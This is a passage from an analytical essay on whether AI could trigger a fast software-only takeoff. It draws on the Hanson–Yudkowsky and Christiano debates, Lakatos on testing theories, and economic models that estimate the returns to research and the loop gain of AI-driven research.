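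This assumes that an expert-level system needs no more computing to run than today's systems, and the first one may need far more. If a day of its work took a thousand times as much computing, OpenAI could run 20,000 copies, still ten times the staff of the 2,000-person company. If it took a million times as much, OpenAI could run only 20, and a failure would again provide almost no evidence.

The lack of any speed-up becomes hard to explain when the AI workforce is large. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number does not double the pace of progress. But even if the pace rose only with the square root of the workforce, adding 20,000 AI researchers to 2,000 people would more than triple it, and adding a million would make it about 22 times as fast. The company also needs enough chips for all these researchers to run experiments, but ideally it would buy no more during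 the test. If it did keep buying chips and progress still did not speed up, that would be stronger evidence against fast recursive self-improvement.

The test also has to last long enough. In Chan and colleagues' calculation for full automation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does today, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this with a case where every doubling takes 4.5 months.

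| Time since full automation | Gain in efficiency if doublings shorten | Gain if they stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 12 months | 13 times | 6 times |
| 17 months | about 500 times | 14 times |

After six months, nobody could tell these scenarios apart. After a year, they differ by a factor of about two, which is no more than measures of efficiency usually differ from each other. After 17 months, the difference is unmistakable.

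The strength of the evidence depends on how many rounds of self-improvement the test included, as well as how many months it lasted. Large training runs now take three months or more, so if every round needs one, six months allows at most two rounds. Developers can shorten each round by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one. Anyone running the test should record the number of rounds and whether they were getting shorter, since a failure after two rounds is much weaker evidence than a failure after ten.

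We also need to define what would count as failing. The AI might make no difference to the pace of progress, which would count against every version of the claim. It might raise the pace tenfold at once and then hold it there, which would support claim (c), years of progress in months, but not claim (b), self-sustaining acceleration. Or the pace might rise for a while and then drop as new ideas became harder to find.

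A strong test of claim (b) might run for 18 months at a company where outside testers have confirmed that the AI can do the whole job of a skilled researcher. The company would run at least ten times as many copies of the AI as it has human researchers, have chips to spare for experiments, and neither pause the work nor hide the results. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the fourth doubling of software efficiency should take only about two months. If it took as long as the first, somebody who had expected full automation to lead to a takeoff should give up most of their confidence.

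No company has met these conditions, so under this test the absence of a takeoff so far is not evidence against fast recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

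### The next level might be enough

A commenter on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* pointed out that if the first AIs that can replace human workers do not set off a takeoff, some later advance still might. So when no takeoff follows, even a strict test shows only that the capabilities reached so far are not enough.

J. S. Hall had already raised the idea of a critical level, asking whether there is "a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit", and compared it to universality in the theory of computation. The commenter thought this level might lie above the human one, because a takeoff may depend on some mental resource that people can hardly increase but AIs could, such as the ability to find good designs after very few experiments. People would learn little about its effects by watching human researchers, just as they could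 not have learned how fast COVID-19 would spread by studying the years before it existed. The commenter agreed that each failure lowers the probability of a takeoff, but expected the probability to take a while to fall far.

We can calculate how quickly it falls. Suppose Anna is 70% confident that there is a critical level. She considers five candidates equally likely, at 14% each: an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading company, as good as the best researcher there, as good as the best in the field, as good as the best scientist who ever lived, and far better than any human. Suppose also that the tests are strict enough that a takeoff is certain to show if the AI has reached the critical level.

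An AI as good as a typical researcher arrives, and nothing happens. Anna has to drop the 14% she had on that level. What remains is 56% on the four higher levels and 30% on none, so her confidence in a takeoff becomes

0.56 / (0.56 + 0.30) = 65%.

After three failures, her probability is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.30), or 48%. She still puts the odds close to even, although AI has overtaken the best researcher in the field without a takeoff.

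Ben also starts at 70%, but he puts 50% on the typical researcher and only 5% on each of the other four levels. After one failure he is at

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 40%.

| Failures so far | Anna's confidence in a takeoff | Ben's confidence in a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| One | 65% | 40% |
| Two | 58% | 33% |
| Three | 48% | 25% |
| Four | 32% | 14% |

Anna and Ben began with the same confidence and saw the same result, but its likelihood ratio was 0.8 for Anna and 0.29 for Ben. How much a failure should lower a believer's confidence depends on where the believer had placed the critical level beforehand, and outsiders can't know that unless the believer has said so. People who rely on models like Chan and colleagues' are in Ben's position, because in those models the acceleration starts at full automation.

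A failed test does little to lower Anna's confidence because, before the first test, she gave only a 14% chance that an AI as good as a typical researcher would set off a takeoff. With that estimate, she could not consistently have warned people that a takeoff would probably follow as soon as AI could do a researcher's job. Someone who gives that warning and then lowers their confidence by only five points after a failure has been using two different sets of probabilities.

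Her list can't go on forever either, at least if she believes in a software-only takeoff. The commenter noted that if the wait is long enough, AI companies will earn tens of trillions of dollars and buy a hundred times as much compute. A takeoff after that would no longer clearly be due to software alone.

The post's author replied that a failure at the human level would also be evidence against fast self-improvement at higher levels. Early in a takeoff, the author argued, AIs might look much like a very large human workforce, especially if people still managed them. If the returns to that kind of labour were too low, the takeoff would be less likely to start. The commenter answered that this early period is not relevant, because the takeoff begins only when AIs can increase the resource that people can't.

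Anna's calculation doesn't settle this, because it uses only the fact that the AI failed. A tester could also measure how far the AI fell short. The loop gain is how much further improvement each improvement produces through the AI's own research. Above 1, the process accelerates by itself. A pile of uranium works similarly, since each atom that splits may cause others to split. *Why AI may not foom* quotes Yudkowsky on the huge difference between an average of 0.9994 further splittings, where the reaction dies out, and 1.0006, where it grows. Adding a little more uranium to a pile at 0.9994 could push it past 1, and a small improvement to an AI just below 1 might do the same.

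Suppose the first human-level AI fails to take off and has a loop gain of 0.3, and Anna thinks a figure that low is three times as likely if there is no critical level as if there is a higher one. Her confidence that a critical level exists drops to 38% instead of 65%. If the loop gain is 0.95 and rising, and she thinks this is three times as likely if there is a higher level, her confidence rises to 85%. The AI did not take off in either case, so the loop gain is the most useful part of the result.

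### Revising a theory and rescuing it

If a system reaches the level at which believers expected fast self-improvement and it doesn't happen, they can always say that the required level is higher. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists constantly do this sort of thing and are often right to. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) imagines a planet that strays from the path Newton's laws predict. A physicist keeps Newton's laws and proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When a new telescope finds no such planet, he says that a cloud of dust must be hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he blames a magnetic field for disturbing the satellite's instruments. A second satellite finds no magnetic field. Then either he proposes another explanation or everyone forgets the matter.

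If a human-level system did not speed up its own development, someone who expects fast self-improvement could still claim, without contradiction, that it starts at a higher level of ability. A prediction comes from a theory together with other assumptions. When it fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure doesn't show which. Lakatos called the central ideas that scientists refuse to give up the hard core of a research programme, and the assumptions they are willing to change its protective belt. Here the hard core is that self-improvement becomes explosive above some critical level. The protective belt includes the height of that level and the numbers of copies and chips.

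Lakatos judged such changes by what the programme predicts afterwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither earlier versions nor rival theories would lead anyone to expect, and some of these predictions come true. A programme that only explains its failures after the event is degenerating.

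Changing an assumption to save a theory sometimes proves right and sometimes wrong, and astronomy has examples of both. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, nobody could see this shift. His followers could save the theory by assuming a greater distance to the stars, and they were right. Astronomers found the shift in 1838 with better telescopes, long after they had accepted the theory for other reasons. Mercury's orbit, however, changed in a way that Newton's laws could not explain unless some other large body was affecting it. No such body existed, and Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually explained the change.

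When a human-level system fails to speed up its own development, nobody can be sure whether raising the level of ability said to be required will turn out to be right. But they can check whether the revised claim makes a prediction that could be false. Suppose the first human-level AI fails, and a believer blames its research taste. The records should then show that the AI ran experiments quickly but chose them poorly, and a later system that chooses as well as the company's best researchers should make progress speed up within a year, even with the same number of chips. A sceptic would expect no such speed-up. If it happens, the believer has learned something from the failure. Someone who says only that the AI wasn't intelligent enough has predicted nothing that a sceptic would deny, since both sides expect a more intelligent AI to do better research.

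The commenter's argument about a hidden mental resource falls between these cases. The commenter made it before any failure, so it is not an excuse. But the commenter also said that people may not recognise the resource until AIs begin to increase it, and nobody can test for a resource they cannot identify. The argument would become a useful addition to the theory if someone picked a candidate, such as the number of experiments an AI needs to find a given improvement, and said how low that number would have to go.

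Anna and Ben's probabilities give another way to spot a rescue. After the first failure, Anna's probability for the second level rises from 14% to 16%, and Ben's from 5% to 10%, because one of the alternatives has been ruled out. Suppose Ben instead moved the whole 50% from the first level to the second and said he was still 70% confident. That would be justified only if he had learned a great deal about the second level from the test of the first, as he might have if the loop gain had come out at 0.95. Adding a sixth level after the fifth has failed would be the same mistake, unless he had reserved some probability for levels he hadn't thought of.

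If progress does speed up after full automation, sceptics can likewise say that it will stop at the next level, and then at the one after that. They may be right, since some limit must exist, but a useful forecast needs a stated level and a reason for choosing it.

Lakatos would have disliked this calculation, because he accepted Popper's argument that every scientific theory has a probability of zero. He was also more patient with struggling theories than someone following these numbers would be. He thought a new programme may need decades before it predicts anything successfully, and that people can honestly stick with one that is doing badly so long as its record stays public. But Newton's followers had earned some patience through successes such as the return of Halley's comet, which arrived 72 years later, when and where Halley had predicted. The theory of fast takeoff has no such success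 yet, because its distinctive prediction concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. Its first strict test will therefore matter more than another planet straying from its predicted path mattered to Newton's theory.

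## Does the gradual progress of AI so far count against a sudden jump?

Nobody has run such a test, so both sides have to argue from past progress. AI, science and industry have all improved for decades without exploding. Whether this counts against a sudden jump depends on what each side expected beforehand, and a few people wrote that down early.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected in 2008

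The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

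The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected the same of AI. Projects would learn from one another's leaks and settle on common standards, which would make copying easier and large leads rare.

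Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team a little but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. He expected the real explosion to come once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. He also doubted that AI projects could share much. In his view, an AI couldn't read a concept, such as "apple", learned by an AI of a different design, and learning it from scratch would be easier than importing it.

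Yudkowsky then listed the outcomes his analysis allowed. In one, programmers with only partial insight push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, though it cannot improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". He ruled out an outcome in which programmers push an AI past the level of a very smart human and it keeps improving smoothly. He also ruled out what he took to be Hanson's forecast, an economy of many specialised AIs that trade skills and improve together.

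### How those expectations have fared

Hanson was largely right about sharing. In late 2026 several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have frontier models with similar capabilities. They have all built on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

AI has also followed a path much like the one Yudkowsky said would count against his view. Developers made their models larger, trained them on more data and fixed many details, though they could not fully explain how the models worked. The models improved year by year, and businesses and researchers found them useful long before the models could do everything people can.

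Hanson did worse on other points. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could automate a job like biology research without building a mind able to learn many other jobs. Today's leading models are indeed general, and the same one can write software, translate and discuss a diagnosis. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models have come much closer to this than he expected. But he added that AI would have to inherit a great deal of what humans already know, and models get much of this knowledge from training on human writing. So the record doesn't settle whether AI needs many small insights or a few deep ones.

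The evidence so far most weakens claim (d), that one project leaves the others behind in days or weeks. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside one project mainly because he thought designs would differ too much, but they turned out to be similar. A company could still pull away by keeping its automated researchers' discoveries secret, so (d) is not refuted, but it has lost much of its original support. The evidence hardly weakens claim (c), years of progress in months, because several companies can be level with one another and all speed up together.

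### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the case for gradual change in economic terms in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already be very valuable. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in modern economic history, since doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, while output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

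Economic history mostly fits his pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the test. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from raising output much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when most of the delay is in approving it. He also denied that a slightly worse technology has slightly smaller effects. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane, for instance, were not simply aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

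World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one. Both men expected this at the present stage, so it barely favours either view. It also gives little reason to expect a long warning. A calculation in the LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human work perfectly and that AI output triples every year. The table shows the results, with human output fixed at 100.

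| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet AI adds only 2.5% to growth in year 1, and four years later the economy doubles in a year.

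The record gives more support to Christiano's broader expectation that visible effects would come before extreme ones. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, although it still fails at some research tasks. Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in 2021, saying that any fast takeoff will have forerunners that people can point to afterwards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. That is probably true, but in 2008 he had called smooth progress unlikely, and anyone who held that view should be somewhat less confident after seeing smooth progress.

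### Had the decisive feedback begun?

People who expect a jump can also reply that human researchers produced nearly all of this progress, so it shows only how fast humans improve AI. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how extrapolation can fail. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each step but the last, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the last step it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Someone extrapolating from the earlier steps alone would have expected it to level off again.

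This reply is sound for the years when AI did almost no AI research, because both sides expected progress to be gradual during that period. It is less convincing now that AI does part of the research at companies such as Anthropic, because some of the feedback has begun.

Fermi himself was not surprised. He had calculated that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and there are signs as a reactor approaches that point. If each neutron leads on average to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. While k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the original supply, which is twice the supply at k = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. AI's loop gain should work similarly, because each improvement that people make leads to further improvements through AI's own research. If the loop gain rises gradually towards 1, the same human effort should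 produce more and more progress well before any explosion. Someone who says the decisive feedback is still to come should therefore expect some acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, which makes measurements from 2025 and 2026 far more useful than those from earlier decades.

Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that there is a "very huge gap" in behaviour between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He is right if the process runs for long enough. After 10,000 rounds, one neutron has led to about a thousand others in the first case and 22 million in the second, but after ten rounds it has led to about ten in both. Neutrons get through thousands of rounds very quickly, whereas a round of AI development can take months. The threshold would be sharp for AI only if the rounds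 became much shorter, or if the loop gain jumped from well below 1 to well above it.

### Chollet's argument from science

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that civilisation has long been improving itself recursively, and that the result has been roughly linear progress. He reasoned that human problem-solving depends mostly on shared tools such as books, computers and science, which people use to make better tools. In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system typically turns another part into a bottleneck.

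*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) offers a model of why exponentially growing resources bring only linear progress. In the model, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and each requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers take turns, and each has 100 points of effort to put into whichever remaining discoveries give the most impact. On average, the first researcher's discoveries have a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that research gets exponentially harder.

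His scores fall by 61% and then by 21%, so the decline isn't exponential, which would mean falling by the same percentage each time. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, close to the 801, 1,133 and 1,387 we would see if progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers. If that pattern holds and the number of researchers grows exponentially, progress also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the field starts to run out of discoveries.

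Chollet then applied the idea that difficulty rises exponentially to an AI that improves itself, and concluded that its progress would slow towards zero. But he allowed that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. That early growth would be sufficient for a fast takeoff if it lasted long enough.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He pointed out that world output has grown exponentially, which would be impossible if bottlenecks always held self-improving systems to linear growth. He largely agreed that recent science has progressed linearly, but he blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to slow a single AI in the same way. He also guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might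 be only 50 times faster because the researchers would have to wait for experiments, but he thought that would still be an enormous change.

The growth of world output is a good counterexample to the claim that progress must be linear, but it is poor evidence for an explosion, because modern economies have grown at fairly steady rates even though they reinvest constantly and employ far more researchers than they used to. Chollet's examples show that a feedback loop can run for centuries without exploding when it depends on slow steps, such as training people or building factories. They apply to AI to the extent that AI research depends on equally slow steps. Yudkowsky's figure of 50 is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower if experiments take up most of the research time.

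### Evolution, chess and Moore's law

A jump with little warning would require a small change in design to bring a large gain in ability. Yudkowsky's main evidence that this can happen is human evolution. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, but only humans build spacecraft. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds that the step from Homo erectus to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus, as it should have if each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much evolution as the last.

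Brain size supports the same conclusion. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection favours one only if the benefit of the extra ability outweighs the extra energy use. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. MIRI infers in its reply that additional brain tissue became more valuable over that time, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too.

Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers want useful systems at every stage and so should find useful ones below the human level. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small set of genetic changes had led to a huge range of new abilities, and AI designers might come across something similar. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer at length but finds only slightly more reason to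 expect a very fast takeoff. That seems about right, because human evolution makes a jump plausible but is only one case, and human technology also needed many generations to accumulate knowledge.

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's account against history. If changes to whatever does the improving matter most, human culture should have raised the growth rate far more than farming or industry did. Hanson estimates that all three raised it by similar amounts. His estimates for early humans are necessarily rough, but the result could have supported Yudkowsky's account instead.

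Chess shows that the returns on extra study or computing depend on the method. In the 2008 debate, Michael Vassar observed that human players' rankings rise roughly in line with the time they spend studying, while a search program needs exponentially more computing for the same rise. Yudkowsky attributed this to the chess computer Deep Blue searching through possible moves, while the champion Garry Kasparov relied on patterns he had learned. He guessed that an AI somewhere between the two might need 10,000 times the computing power to improve itself ten times as fast.

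Yudkowsky gave a stronger example in his reply to Chollet, AlphaGo Zero, which went from nothing to far above human level at the board game Go in three days of playing against itself. But a game of Go is quick and has a clear winner. An AI that tries a new training method may have to wait weeks for the result, so AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about the speed of AI research.

Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is the work of engineers whose brains don't get faster. In 2008 Yudkowsky returned to his earlier argument that if the engineers ran on their own chips, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. If they thought 64 times as fast, even a stall that would last ten years at human speed would be over in about eight weeks. The argument assumes that factories and experiments speed up as much as the engineers do, and Yudkowsky said he did not mean it as a realistic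 forecast.

Yudkowsky drew a test for real companies from the example. Suppose Intel received chips from six doublings in the future. Its engineers would work 64 times as fast if they ran on the chips, but progress might hardly change if they only used the chips as tools. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not said how large an effect had to be to count as strong feedback, and that the model left out features of even the simplest growth models.

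### Stating a curve that history could refute

These arguments rarely ended in agreement, because each side could choose the history that suited it. As a remedy, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposes that each side write down a curve for the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Each side would also state which past observations would prove its curve wrong.

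Yudkowsky describes three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only logarithmically with effort. An AI that puts in 100 units of work gains about 4.61, and reinvesting that gain raises the figure to 4.65, where it stays. In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributes roughly to Hanson, AI adds to the world economy's steady growth and gradually speeds it up. In an "intelligence explosion", each gain quickly leads to a larger one.

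Human evolution counts against the fizzle, at least below the human level, because progress there did not become exponentially harder. Economic growth also counts against it and fits combustion well. Neither rules out an explosion, because human ancestors and economies could not redesign the brains they depended on. But the explosion curve has not passed a comparable test, because its main prediction is about a range of ability that history does not cover. Its supporters could make it testable by saying how much AI progress each doubling of research effort should produce, which economists have since tried to estimate from the history of software.

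## How weak would the returns to research have to be?

Economists already have an equation for the kind of curve that Yudkowsky wanted each side to state. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain how research drives growth, and most recent models of self-improving AI start from it. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

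The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises. With β at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% longer than the one before.

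A field with a fixed staff therefore slows down whenever β is above zero. To keep a steady pace, it has to keep hiring, at a rate that depends on the ratio λ/β. This ratio, called the returns to research, or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 2, a field that doubles its effort every two years doubles its efficiency every year.

Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays high. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Over that period, research effort doubled a little over four times and chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. Chip design didn't explode, because people did the research and better chips don't increase the number of researchers.

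### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = K × A. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

and the growth rate is δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β). This rises with A if λ is greater than β, in other words if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then adds enough researchers to more than make up for the harder ideas. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, and below 1 it falls. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for 1+λ−β, which is a different number but passes 1 at the same point.)

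If r is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, which is claim (b), but it may be slow. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and that AI researchers never duplicate work, so λ is 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | never |
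| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 7.6 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.2 years |

Duplicated work lengthens these times. With λ at 0.5, the time is more than two years even if r is 1.9. Chan and colleagues' own figure for a tenfold pace is about a year and a half, if r stays around the 1.2 to 1.9 they cite and nothing else slows progress.

So an r slightly above 1 would not bring a takeoff within a year unless automation also sped up progress a lot at the start. That might happen, because a company could suddenly have millions of AI researchers. Suppose that software efficiency has been tripling every year and that full automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast. If r is 0.8, the pace starts falling at once, but the first year still brings almost five years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the second year brings two. If r is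 0.5, the first year brings a little over two years' worth and the second about seven months' worth.

As long as r stays below 1, it therefore rules out (b). Claim (c), years of progress in months, could still be true with an r of 0.8 if the initial push were large. Only an r nearer 0.5 or a small push would rule it out.

### What the history of software suggests

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the statistical methods and tries them on cases ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software. Eth and Davidson's March 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, divides the speed of improvement in different areas of software by the growth in research inputs. Davidson and Houlden later estimated r from computer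 vision, and Ho and Whitfill estimated it for several subfields of AI. Tadepalli presents a new result alongside these.

| Estimate | Software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
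| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

No range lies entirely below 1, and only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. Results like these could easily have come from a true r of either 0.8 or 1.5, so they are weak evidence for either side. The six estimates are also not independent, because two cover the same field and Tadepalli's builds on earlier measurements.

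The uncertainty in Tadepalli's figure comes from estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient. An automated workforce grows when AI needs less computing to run, so Tadepalli relies mainly on the fall in the computing needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, supplemented by three estimates based on training costs. Together they suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r just above 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, and whether r is above or below 1 depends on which is right.

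An r above 1 is also not enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration while tasks that still need people put a ceiling on research output. Tadepalli shows that this ceiling must also double more than once for each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli estimates how fast the ceiling rises by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still had to do. After leaving out gains from larger training runs, Tadepalli finds that the ceiling doubles 3.45 times per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

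On these figures, automation is probably fast enough, and r is the more doubtful condition. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49%, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. The method also treats the length of a task as the only measure of its difficulty. Deciding which experiment to run next may take a good researcher five minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well. If so, the ceiling rises more slowly than 3.45 suggests.

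### Following an improvement round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that applies both before and after full automation, and they express it in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more fertiliser makes a harvest 0.3% larger, the elasticity is 0.3.

Suppose that the efficiency of AI software rises by 1%. Let c be the elasticity of AI capability with respect to efficiency, so capability rises by c%. Let u be the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, where research effort combines people, AI researchers and chips for experiments. Research effort then rises by u × c%, and by Jones's equation this adds λ × u × c% to the growth rate. Harder ideas take β% off it. Growth speeds up if λ × u × c is greater than β, and dividing both sides by β gives

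r × u × c > 1.

The left-hand side is the loop gain. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1% to the workforce, so u × c equals 1 and the condition is again that r is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then put in the best numbers they could find. They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency was roughly tripling each year, as were staff and chips. They measure capability with the exponential of the ECI, so each extra ECI point multiplies capability by the same factor. They estimate c at about 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

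One more ECI point therefore requires about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort if r is 1. The loop sustains itself only if an AI that is one point better raises research productivity by at least that much. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

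The elasticity u is the hardest of the three to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it, so they use a rough calculation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold labour uplift. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. Dividing this by the required 15% gives a loop gain of about 0.6.

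### What a loop gain of 0.6 would do

A loop gain below 1 can still make AI progress much faster. Without help from AI, efficiency grows at r × g, where g is the growth rate of outside effort, meaning people and chips. With help from AI, a fraction G of the growth comes back as further growth. In the simplest version,

growth = r × g + G × growth,

which gives growth = r × g / (1 − G). The feedback multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − G), the same formula as for the neutrons in Fermi's reactor. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the pace, so software that used to become three times as efficient each year now becomes nine times as efficient. A gain of 0.6 raises the pace 2.5 times and a gain of 0.9 raises it tenfold.

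None of these is an explosion, because the faster pace lasts only as long as the company keeps adding people and chips. If it stopped adding them, with G at 0.5, r at 1 and no duplicated work, efficiency would be growing half as fast by the time it had quadrupled.

Reaching the higher pace also takes time. This table assumes that outside effort triples every year, that r and λ are both 1, and that the loop gain jumps from zero to the value shown and stays there.

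| Loop gain | Pace after one year | Pace after two years | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.5 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 1.1 | 3.75 times | 45 times | no limit |

After one year, a company with a gain of 0.9 would look much like one with a gain of 0.6 whose pace had stopped rising. An observer who measures a doubling of pace therefore can't infer the loop gain without also knowing how long the feedback has been running and whether the pace is still rising.

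### How firm is the 15%?

Writing for METR, two of the researchers behind Cunningham et al. call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The results are sensitive to small changes in the inputs, which supports their caution.

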